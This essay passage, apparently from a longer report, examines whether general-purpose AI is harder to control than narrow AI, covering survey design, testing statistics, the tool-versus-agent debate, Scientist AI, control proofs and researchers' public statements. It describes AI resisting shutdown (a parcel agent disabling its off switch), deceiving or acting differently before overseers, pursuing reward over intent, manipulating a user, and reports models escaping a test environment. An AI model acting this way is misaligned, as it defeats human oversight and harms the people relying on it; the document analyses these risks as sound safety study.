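n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

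The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. The square brackets contain the variation expected within the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the difference. At a response rate of 10%, about what AI Impacts got in 2024, researchers would need to send 2,900 invitations per group, or 5,800 in total. At the 17% that Zhang and colleagues got in 2019, they would need to send about 1,700 per group.

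The same 580 people could be split among all eight detailed descriptions, with about 73 reading each one instead of 290. Half would still read about a narrow system, whatever its capability and autonomy, so the survey could measure the average effect of breadth. It could measure the average effects of capability and autonomy in the same way. The two groups with short descriptions would need another 580 people.

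Some researchers may believe that breadth matters more when a system is autonomous. Testing this would be much harder because it means comparing two differences, and detecting a 10-point change in the effect of breadth takes about four times as many people. At a 10% response rate, the detailed descriptions alone would then require about 23,200 invitations, more than the 19,874 that AI Impacts sent in 2024. Detecting small gaps also takes a large sample. The survey would need almost 1,100 people per group to distinguish 80% from 75%.

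A low response rate would be less of a problem here than in a survey that estimates how worried researchers are. People would decide whether to take part before seeing a description, so worried researchers should be equally common in every group. The gap between the groups' answers would then be a fair measure for those who responded, but it might be different among those who did not.

### What the results would mean

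The common claim that researchers trust narrow systems but not general-purpose ones would be supported only if agreement were high for the narrow system and below half, for example 40%, for the general-purpose one. A result of 80% against 70% would show a gap, but it would support only the first half of the claim, because most researchers would be confident about both systems.

The claim would be weaker if the gap appeared only with the short descriptions and nearly disappeared once capability, autonomy and access were the same. Researchers would still distrust general-purpose AI as they imagine it, but not because it can do many tasks. A large effect of autonomy would suggest the same, because it would imply that researchers also doubt that a narrow system acting alone can be controlled. Low agreement for both kinds of system would also weaken the claim.

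Higher agreement for the general-purpose system would support the opposite of the claim. This could happen if researchers thought a system with broad knowledge would be more likely to recognise a dangerous dose and alert the staff. Finding no difference would count against the claim only if the survey were large enough to detect one. With 50 people per group, the margin of error on the gap would be about 17 points, so even a true gap of 10 points could easily go undetected.

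## Why might general systems be harder to control?

No survey has isolated the effect of breadth on researchers' confidence, but anyone can examine the reasons for expecting breadth to matter. The usual argument has four premises:

- To control a system, people have to state what they want from it and check that it does that.
- A broader system meets more kinds of situation and can take more kinds of action, so people have more to state and more to check.
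- A capable general system may know enough about the people checking it to behave differently when they are watching.
- A system that pursues a goal can usually achieve more of it by keeping resources and avoiding shutdown.

Even a weak general system is harder to control because there is more to check. But a system needs considerable capability to know about its overseers, and it needs a goal to have a motive to avoid shutdown, so those parts of the argument don't apply to everything people call general-purpose AI.

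### Stating what people want

People control many things without fully specifying what they want. A taxi passenger names her destination but doesn't list the streets to avoid, because she can easily correct the driver at any point. Incomplete instructions are a serious problem mainly when mistakes are hard to notice, happen too fast to stop, or do irreversible damage.

Narrow systems can have all of those features. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated programs that did nothing but trade, and had too little oversight, caused a trillion-dollar stock market crash lasting about 36 minutes.

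A more general system still needs longer instructions. A Go program needs none beyond the rules of the game. Someone who asks a general assistant to find her a cheap flight would never think to write down that it shouldn't use a stolen card, invent a bereavement to get a discount, or cancel her other bookings to free up money, but she is relying on it to do none of these things.

### Counting what could happen

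A system that chooses among *b* actions at each of *n* steps can produce *b*^*n* different sequences of actions. The number grows very quickly:

| System | Choices at each step | Steps | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage detector, one scan | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Haemorrhage detector, twenty scans | 2 | 20 | About 1 million |
| Agent with ten actions | 10 | 20 | 10^20 |
| Opening of a Go game | About 350 | 20 | About 10^51 |

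At a billion per second, a computer would need more than 3,000 years to check all of the agent's sequences. *On Controllability of AI* quotes a similar argument by Werkhoven and colleagues, who think it becomes impossible to tell a system what to do in complex, unpredictable environments because the number of combinations of states and actions grows too large.

The detector is much easier to check than you would expect from its million possible sequences, because its answer on one scan doesn't change the next scan. A radiologist can therefore judge the twenty answers separately. An agent's steps depend on each other. For example, deleting a file is harmless if the agent copied it first but disastrous otherwise, so a tester has to look at whole sequences of steps.

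The Go program has vastly more possible sequences than the agent and is still easy to control, so the number of sequences isn't the real difficulty. One short rule covers all of the program's sequences: no move on the board can hurt anyone. The agent is harder to control because nobody has a short rule that separates its acceptable sequences from the others. If its owner gave it an eleventh action, making payments, the number of sequences would grow less than sevenfold, but some of the new ones would be thefts, which matters far more than the increase in number.

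Testers don't have to check every sequence anyway. If an agent completes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand tasks, because a system with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 less than 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05

This calculation doesn't depend on how many sequences are possible, but it assumes that the test tasks are typical of the ones the agent will meet in use. That is harder to ensure for a general-purpose system. Testers can draw examples from a specialised system's operating domain, but users of a general-purpose system keep inventing new tasks, so testers don't know what a typical sample would look like. A developer who wanted the same assurance for each of 1,000 kinds of task would also need three million tests, and somebody would have to judge the results. Assurance for a general-purpose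 system therefore takes more work and is less complete, though it isn't impossible.

Testing doesn't necessarily cover a narrow task well either. Whittlestone and Clarke describe an experiment in which researchers made tiny changes to a picture of a stop sign, and a model for recognising traffic signs misclassified it as a yield sign. Although the model had only one task, there were far too many possible pictures to test.

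### Overseers and the off switch

Random tests are also informative only if a system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. A haemorrhage detector has no information about radiologists or hospital audits, so it cannot adjust its answers to suit them. A language model, however, has learned from an enormous amount of writing about people, including how they test AI.

In a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), AI safety researcher Sam Marks described how training could go wrong. In his example, people train a model by pressing a thumbs-up button whenever its answer pleases them. During training, "the button was pressed" and "the person was happy" always go together, so people can't tell from the results which of the two the model has learned to pursue. The difference would appear only when the model had a chance to get the button pressed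 without pleasing anyone. Marks also pointed out that training can reward deception only once a model is good enough at it to succeed. Years of reassuring tests on weaker models might therefore be little evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

This problem arises from a system's knowledge of people, which narrow systems can also have. For example, a system built solely to persuade customers could know a great deal about human weaknesses. But general-purpose models routinely acquire such knowledge, while most narrow systems don't need it.

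A system that knows how to evade control still needs a reason to do so. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, very different final goals can provide one, because they lead to similar intermediate goals, such as getting resources and staying switched on, which help with almost anything.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to sort as many parcels as possible over 100 days. It sorts 1,000 a day, and its owners plan to switch it off after day 50. If it lets them, it will sort 50,000 parcels. If it spends one day disabling the switch, it will sort 99,000. A program that picked the plan with the highest total would disable the switch, even if it had no fear of death or dislike of its owners.

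Small changes to the example remove the motive. If the agent's goal covered only today's parcels, or stopped counting parcels after the planned shutdown, the agent would lose 1,000 parcels and gain nothing by spending a day on the switch. The agent also has to know that the switch exists and be able to reach it. A Go program meets neither condition, even though its goal is to win.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects an AI to escape human control irreversibly if it strongly wants some outcome in the world, if that want outweighs any habits of obedience, and if it is capable enough. Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to worry about capable systems with long-term goals, but it doesn't show that every general-purpose system has such goals.

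### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made that objection in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of superhuman AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his complaint that the institute simply assumed any AGI would be an agent. People often recommended a 2008 paper by Omohundro to him as proof that AGI would have certain goals, but the paper defined artificial intelligence as something that has goals and acts on them.

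Karnofsky's alternative was an AGI that worked like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. In his terms, a tool calculates which action would do best on some measure and explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action it calculates is best. *Tools versus agents* illustrates the difference with a request to "prevent human suffering". An AI might consider two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases. A tool would show both to its user, who would reject the first, whereas an agent would carry out whichever scored higher.

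If Karnofsky was right, a system that recommended actions without carrying them out could be as broad and capable as any agent but much safer. Autonomy would then be the main source of danger, and breadth would matter much less.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute raised one objection in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that people often can't judge the plan they see. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could verify that the protein would fold as promised. The user would have to trust the tool or give up its benefits. The radiologists in the previous sections can overrule a haemorrhage detector because they can read the scan themselves. Users who can't make such an independent judgement gain little control from having to approve a tool's recommendations.

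Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how a tool might fail if programmers instead told it to produce plans that people understand and predictions that come true. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of his disease, and the tool replies that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, so the disease is gone, the cure cost nothing and the prediction was correct. The tool only gave an answer, but it chose that answer for its effect on the patient. This is a danger only if the tool selects answers by their effects, which Google Maps does not do. Yudkowsky argued that a tool has to select its explanations somehow, and that "just make suggestions" is not yet specific enough to program.

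He also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software normally works as a tool. A car adjusts its fuel mixture and a computer moves data around its memory without a person's approval.

The essayist Gwern went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that competition will turn tools into agents even if tools are safer. Part of his argument is about speed. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time needed for each decision, and the software becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

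1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

When a person accounts for half the time a task takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. A trading firm that kept its human reviewers would lose to one that removed them. Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. People at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting the human partners' mistakes.

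He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to think about a problem. An agent can always do a tool's job by only giving advice, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

Gwern's essay forecasts what people will build, so it leaves open Karnofsky's claim that general tools would be easier to control. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the move to agents. The spread of coding agents fits his forecast, but the Bank of England's surveys suggest that UK financial firms still rarely let AI decide alone. Whittlestone and Clarke also expect commercial pressure for autonomy, and they consider it unclear how humans would oversee decisions that are too fast or too hard to understand.

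In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky announced that he had become less confident in tools. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. His 2012 proposal had also relied on users being able to see how a system reached its answer, which deep learning made very hard. He didn't abandon the idea, but he now thought it was more likely to prove infeasible.

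### Bounded services and Scientist AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general capability could come from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, rather than from a single mind pursuing its own goals. One service might design a bridge, another might check the design and a third might estimate its cost. Together, the services could eventually do almost anything, including developing new services, while each remained about as easy to specify and test as today's narrow systems.

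The weak point is the connections between services. Somebody has to decide which service runs next and what to do with its output. If a company gave that job to another AI system, told it to "get the bridge built" and let it instruct the other services, the collection would start to look like an agent. Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who wrote *On Controllability of AI*, says flatly that several AIs are harder to make safe than one. That seems too strong, because a service that checks another's work can catch errors, but it may be right where many services interact in untested ways. The time pressure that Gwern describes would encourage companies to remove the people who coordinate the services.

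In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, who led the international safety reports, and his colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a single capable system that is not an agent. It would explain observations and answer questions about the world without acting to change it. They suggest using it to speed up scientific research, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build even smarter AI with less risk than agents would pose.

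A question-answering system could still influence the world through its answers, as Yudkowsky's patient shows. Bengio's team suggests several ways to stop it from learning to do so. One is to train it on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. The system then gets no extra reward when someone acts on its answer, so training doesn't favour answers that change people's behaviour. Another is to ask it only counterfactual questions, about what would happen in a hypothetical situation. For instance, an economist might ask whether a bank would fail if nobody ever read the forecast. The system then couldn't make its prediction come true by starting a panic.

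Scientist AI would be very broad, so the proposal only makes sense if agency is a bigger problem than breadth. The authors see value in keeping the two apart, and would have people use a non-agentic system for the particularly dangerous job of developing superintelligence. However, the design controls only how the system behaves, not what its owners do with it. Anyone with access could turn it into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it which action would earn the most money and then carries out the answer. Access to Scientist AI would therefore need its own controls.

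### How generality could help

Some researchers think that breadth makes part of the control problem easier. A general model may understand what people meant by the measure they chose, whereas a narrow optimiser only pursues it. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's example of a domestic robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because it doesn't realise that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. Russell hoped that AI could learn human values from the vast written and filmed record of what people do, and expected companies to have strong commercial reasons to make this work.

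Yampolskiy's own example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" He describes four ways in which it might respond:

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and stops at a rest area |
| Delegated | Ignores requests altogether and drives to a gym because exercise would do the passenger good |

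A car with more knowledge of people can handle the request better. For example, a car with some common sense can stop on the hard shoulder, which is more useful than stopping in the fast lane. But the same knowledge allows the car to substitute its own judgement, and in the last row the passenger no longer controls where she is going. Yampolskiy concludes that people trade control for safety as they move down the list. The implicit version seems to be an exception, since it is safer than literal obedience and the passenger still decides that the car will stop.

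Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a broader case for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They call AI systems "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside them. Developers also control everything a system sees, and they can reset its memory and run the same experiment thousands of times, which no psychologist can do with a person. Belrose and Pope add that training should remove secret hostile plans, since the parts of the network that hold a plan could do something more useful. They expect each generation of controllable AI to help people control the next.

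The essay compares AI with human beings. Even if AI is easier to control than a person, a general-purpose system could still be harder to control than a Go program, since developers have the same access to both. The essay is therefore a better argument against despair about general-purpose AI than against the view that narrow AI is easier to control.

Critics questioned how useful that access is. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* points to the huge gap between having a network's numbers and understanding what they do. Byrnes writes that it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably answers "apple" and not "banana", while aircraft designers could usually explain an aeroplane's odd behaviour quickly. He also argues that Belrose and Pope's evidence comes from language models and would not apply to a system that keeps learning while it works, because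 such a system would keep changing after its developers had tested it.

Belrose replied in the comments that developers could let the system learn during the experiments and observe the results. She denied that her argument depended on language models and noted that developers can interrupt an AI's reasoning or return it to an earlier state. Her reply is fair for kinds of learning that developers can reproduce in a test, but less convincing for a system that will spend years learning from events nobody has foreseen.

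Marks agreed with more of the essay than its other critics did. He thought AI could probably learn to imitate human value judgements quite easily, and he was very optimistic about models not much smarter than people. But he worried that developers reward answers that look good to them, even if they aren't good. Training might push a model towards such answers even if it understood people perfectly and could tell the difference. General understanding therefore makes a system less likely to misread an instruction, but doesn't ensure that the system aims to follow it.

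Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, accepted that each generation of AI systems could help control the next if every generation reliably shares its developers' aims. But developers might instead rely on monitoring and other safeguards to get useful work from systems they don't fully trust, and those safeguards could stop working once the tasks became too hard for people to oversee. Even if each handover had an independent 95% chance of preserving control, the chance that control survived ten of them would be only about 60%.

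Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, hopes to build control into the design of a general system. In his "objective-driven" approach, the system would use a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then choose the actions that best meet its objectives. Engineers would write some of those objectives as guardrails that later training could not change. This would be an advantage over current language models, which contain no separate list of rules they must satisfy.

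The difficulty is in writing the guardrails. It is easy to state and test a rule that a kitchen robot must keep its knife still when someone is within a metre, but not a rule that it must not manipulate its owner. As Yudkowsky argued about tools, a sentence that sounds safe in English still has to be turned into mathematics. The guardrails would also depend on the system's predictions, so they would fail whenever it wrongly predicted that an action was harmless. LeCun's approach could work well for known dangers, but a broader system needs guardrails against more of them.

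### Can a proof settle the question?

Yampolskiy argues that no design can give people full control of advanced AI. He accepts that people can fully control some narrow AI, such as an unchanging tic-tac-toe program that an expert can verify line by line. He focuses mainly on a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because it is probably the hardest case.

One of his arguments is that an obedient AI ordered to "Disobey!" breaks the order whether it obeys or not. This shows that no system can follow every possible instruction, but the same is true of a soldier or a toy robot with a button marked "disobey", and nobody considers toy robots uncontrollable. An operator can stop a dangerous machine even if it can't follow paradoxical orders.

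He also draws on control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines. The "law of requisite variety" holds that a regulator needs a wide enough range of responses to match the disturbances it faces. This supports the view that broad systems in varied surroundings are harder to regulate. A related result is that a regulator that reacts to errors, as a thermostat reacts when a room gets too cold, can never be perfect, because if it removed every error it would have nothing left to react to. This is less worrying than it sounds, since thermostats have this limit and still keep houses warm.

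Yampolskiy quotes other writers who appeal to the limits of computation. According to the best-known result of this kind, Rice's theorem (1953), no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a particular behaviour, such as never printing the word "apple". This may seem to imply that nobody could ever be sure about an advanced AI.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because engineers choose which program to build. Suppose the software in a drug pump ends with a line that reduces any dose above ten units to ten. An engineer can prove that the software never orders more than ten units, provided the rest of it can't alter or bypass that line. The proof works even if a neural network that nobody understands calculates the dose. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but the engineer needs to check only this one, which she has designed to be easy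 to check.

The theorem doesn't rule out control, but control may still be unachievable. "Never harms the patient" isn't a precise property like "never more than ten units", and a pump that obeys the ten-unit limit could still kill a small child. Developers also don't write a neural network's internal rules by hand, so they can't easily arrange them to make a proof possible. The pump's safety depends on a simple limit outside the network, but a general-purpose agent would need a great many such limits, and no one knows how to list them all.

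Yudkowsky, although pessimistic himself, warned against declaring safe AI impossible in theory. Yampolskiy quotes his argument that the claim covers every possible design, so a single working design would refute it. Yampolskiy replies in part that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable either, and that researchers should establish that it is before investing in solutions. His more important answer is that an imperfect solution is not enough when the stakes are existential, since in such cases "there is no such thing as partial safety".

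A rough calculation shows why he might think so. If a system made a million decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be about 97%. If a separate safeguard caught 999 out of every 1,000 catastrophic decisions in time, that chance would drop to about 0.4%. Imperfect parts can therefore make a fairly safe system, as long as they fail independently. They would no longer fail independently if the system understood the safeguard and worked around it, which is why a system's knowledge of its overseers matters so much to the argument from generality.

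Yampolskiy's standard also makes most sense for the case he chose, a self-improving superintelligence, because people might get only one chance with it. He says they may have several attempts at easier problems. He allows for a compromise in which developers give up some capability to keep some control, and he accepts that the resulting system could be "very beneficial" with limited risk. An engineer who wanted a general-purpose system to be safe enough to use, but never expected perfect control, could agree with him about full control and still build the system.

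## What have researchers said in public about narrow and general AI?

Few prominent public statements about AI compare narrow systems with general ones. Most warn about AI that is extremely capable or that acts without supervision, and readers can easily mistake them for warnings about generality. Three statements from 2025 favour more limited systems, but they differ on which limits matter.

### Three cases for more limited AI

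Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AGI is dangerous because it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with only one of these properties worry him much less, and his chapter on alternatives to AGI, *Engineering the future*, gives an example of each. A program that bids in auctions has only autonomy, a small language model has only generality, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is "capable but narrow and very controllable". He considers systems that combine two of the properties more useful but riskier.

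His preferred alternative, Tool AI, would mix narrow AI with general-purpose AI of roughly human ability, under guaranteed human control.

Generality worries him partly because it makes AI unpredictable. People can't predict a top chess program's moves, but they know it will only play chess. Developers of a general-purpose model can't be sure what kinds of things it will be able to do. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it gained many abilities they had not intended.

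Aguirre adds that predictable scope and behaviour is "really just another way to define narrow AI". If so, narrow systems are predictable partly by definition, because a program that surprised its developers in this way would no longer count as narrow. His definition still allows for mistakes within the intended task, such as a haemorrhage detector missing a bleed.

Aguirre also has limited confidence that people can manage Tool AI. His answer in the chapter is "a clear…maybe", and he considers such tools probably manageable, provided they stay comparable to the most advanced systems of the time. He wrote that in March 2025, so his reassurance may not cover the stronger models that companies have released since.

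Aguirre also wants developers to guarantee limits on what autonomous tools can do. By a guarantee, he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. This is a demanding standard, since many practitioners who assess safety cases doubt that anyone can reliably express their confidence as a probability. He hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually help, but says they currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties.

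The second statement came from Aguirre's own organisation, the Future of Life Institute, so it isn't independent support for his view. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. The first signatories included the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

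A note above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition covers breadth and capability but not autonomy, the third of Aguirre's dangerous properties. The prohibition would therefore apply even to a system that only answered questions, if its answers were good enough. In the institute's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) requires the system to beat people at only "most" cognitive tasks.

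The prohibition doesn't mention narrow AI, but the press release says that leading figures want "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" in areas such as health and energy. Among the signatories it quotes, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt favour such tools. Bengio and Russell don't mention them. Russell says the proposal would merely require adequate safety measures. Bengio says that to advance safely towards superintelligence, scientists must work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people. The statement is therefore better evidence that these two researchers want proof that superintelligence can be controlled than that they trust narrow AI.

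Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, comes closest to making the common claim outright. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposes extremely capable systems that concentrate on particular fields, such as medicine. He writes that his approach "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" because he envisages a series of "domain specific superintelligences". By containment he means securing and controlling a system. He is much less hopeful about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would keep one safe.

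Suleyman gives little evidence that narrower systems would be easier to control. His main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published medical cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. That is evidence that the system is good at diagnosis, but not that people could correct or stop it.

He also proposes "real restrictions on autonomy", so if his systems turned out to be easy to control, the restrictions might be the reason. His first example, a personal companion that would help everyone learn, get things done and feel supported, sounds like a general-purpose assistant rather than a narrow system. He is also inconsistent about how much safety to expect. He promises the benefits of science without the "uncontrollable risks" at one point, but elsewhere he only hopes to avoid "some of the risks".

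### The two statements of 2023

Two earlier statements often appear in the same debate, but neither distinguishes narrow from general AI.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published what became known as the pause letter, which asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter criticized companies for racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that even their creators could not reliably control. The threshold was based on capability, but in practice it would have affected only a few companies with large general-purpose models, because nobody else was building anything so powerful.

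In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. thezvi reproduces it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement refers only to "AI" and doesn't specify how extinction would happen, so a person who feared that terrorists would use a biology model to design a virus could sign it without any doubts about controlling the model.

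### What a signature means

People may sign the same statement for very different reasons. One researcher might sign the *Statement on Superintelligence* because she believes nobody will ever control a superintelligent system. Another might expect engineers to succeed within ten years and want companies to wait until they do. A third might be confident about control but think the public should decide.

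Signatories disagree about what the text asks for. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143, got contributions from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line", and another, who was anonymous, admitted to not having read it all.

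Some signatories wanted to alert regulators, and others wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious. Their worries included misinformation, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power, as well as alignment. The study was a course paper without peer review, and the 37 who replied may not be typical, but it still shows that some experts signed a letter about uncontrollable AI mainly for other reasons.

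Conversely, some people refuse to sign statements they agree with. *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Ishual and others, describes circulating a statement in favour of banning superintelligence among people who had worked on AI safety. Some who shared the view declined because they disliked an ambiguous term, wanted the statement to say how a ban would end, or did not consider themselves expert enough. Others preferred to save their political influence for after a catastrophe, when it might achieve more.

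The post suggests that nervous researchers could promise to sign once enough of their peers have. The number of signatures would then be a poor guide to how many people agree. Suppose 20 researchers support a statement, but each will sign only after five others have, so nobody signs. If five of them drop the condition, all 20 will soon sign, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

Organisers also influence the result by choosing whom to approach. A commenter on the post says they circulated the *Statement on Superintelligence* in secret for some time before its launch, and believes it already had some of its major signatories by then.

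### Why signatures don't give a share of the field

The *Statement on Superintelligence* had more than 15,000 signatures on the day of its launch, according to the Future of Life Institute. It had 32,214 when thezvi wrote about it, and the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000 in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. By July 2026 it had 71,390. The growth shows that more people had heard of the statement, but it isn't evidence that opinion had shifted.

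The 71,390 signatures don't show what share of AI researchers want a ban, because anyone can sign. The signatories include Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, and 5,000 signatures came from a copy of the petition run by Ekō, a campaign group. It would therefore be wrong to divide the signatures by the 165,226 people whom the University College London team counted as authors on recent AI papers, and conclude that 43% of AI researchers want a ban. Even a count of the AI researchers who signed would not give the share, because, as with the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, nobody recorded how many researchers disagreed.

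*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, seems at first to solve this problem because only employees of leading AI companies could sign it. Andrew Trask, whose figures appear in thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, divided the number of signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn, a professional networking site:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
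|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These percentages are shares of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. If Anthropic had 1,500 researchers and all its signatures came from them, 36% of its researchers would have signed. The data doesn't include the actual number of researchers.

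The percentages also don't show how many employees disagreed. Unlike a survey, a letter doesn't record objections, so an employee who objected can't be distinguished from one who was away. The totals are therefore a minimum for support, which could be far higher. Differences between companies are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of employees who signed was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, which might reflect greater concern or more colleagues passing the letter round. Official approval can't fully explain the difference, because both companies endorsed the letter.

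### Expert opinion in the International AI Safety Report

Unlike a petition, a review panel can report disagreement, and both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* described experts as divided about future systems. As mentioned earlier, the 2024 interim edition reported broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control. The February 2026 edition reached a similar judgement.

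Chatbots in 2024 could already write poems, translate contracts and debug programs, yet the interim edition found that experts broadly agreed such systems posed no significant risk of loss of control. These experts evidently did not think that breadth alone makes AI uncontrollable.

That agreement covered control only in the sense of keeping AI from escaping human authority. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent poses no danger of escaping, but it still isn't doing what its user intended. The reports also review only general-purpose AI, so they don't compare it with narrow AI.

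"Broad agreement" is the panel's judgement of the field and doesn't correspond to a particular percentage. A large group of contributors has to accept the wording, so it may be more cautious than what some of them say elsewhere. Bengio led the panel and also signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. These positions are consistent because the review assessed the systems of its time and the petition is about systems that don't exist yet.

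The 2026 edition is already dated, because it came out five months before OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's computers.

### Warnings from inside AI companies

People who work at AI companies know more than outsiders about unreleased systems. Their warnings focus on how capable AI is becoming and how fast.

In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate committee that nobody knew how to make sure AGI would be safe and controlled. In his written testimony, Saunders (2024) explained that human supervisors train current systems by rewarding them when they seem to be doing the right thing, which he thought would not be enough for systems that could find new ways to manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour until after their release. He said that OpenAI's team for solving this problem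 no longer existed and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. His testimony was about AGI, which is general by definition, but the reason he gave for his concern was such systems' ability to deceive people.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The letter says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical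 and governance tools for deliberately pacing progress.

The letter asks for the means to slow down but does not yet ask anyone to do so, which let people with different views on a slowdown sign it. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause. One signatory from OpenAI wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping". Another, Leo Gao, described a "deadly race" and said that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

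Nolan describes the signatories' central concern as a combination of two problems: AI systems might design their successors faster than people could on their own, and the systems' goals might differ from what their developers intended. Neither problem depends on how many kinds of task a system can do. A system that was useless outside AI research could still set off the acceleration the letter describes, though AI research itself involves many kinds of task.

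Some signatories explained their doubts about control more precisely. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed as Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". This is the problem discussed in the previous section, that a system may act differently when nobody is checking. Micah Carroll of OpenAI worried that stronger models would arrive every few weeks and safety work would fall behind.

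Some people still thought the letter was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said it was "softpedaling". He approved of the sentence about losing control but objected to the promise to "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight", because he thinks neither would hold back a self-improving superintelligence. The vagueness was probably deliberate, and thezvi thinks a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important signatories.

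Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he was alarmed by what he had seen in three years there. A resignation is stronger evidence of sincere belief than a signature because it usually means giving up more. But the people most likely to resign over safety are those with the gravest doubts, so Coxon's resignation is weak evidence of what his former colleagues think.

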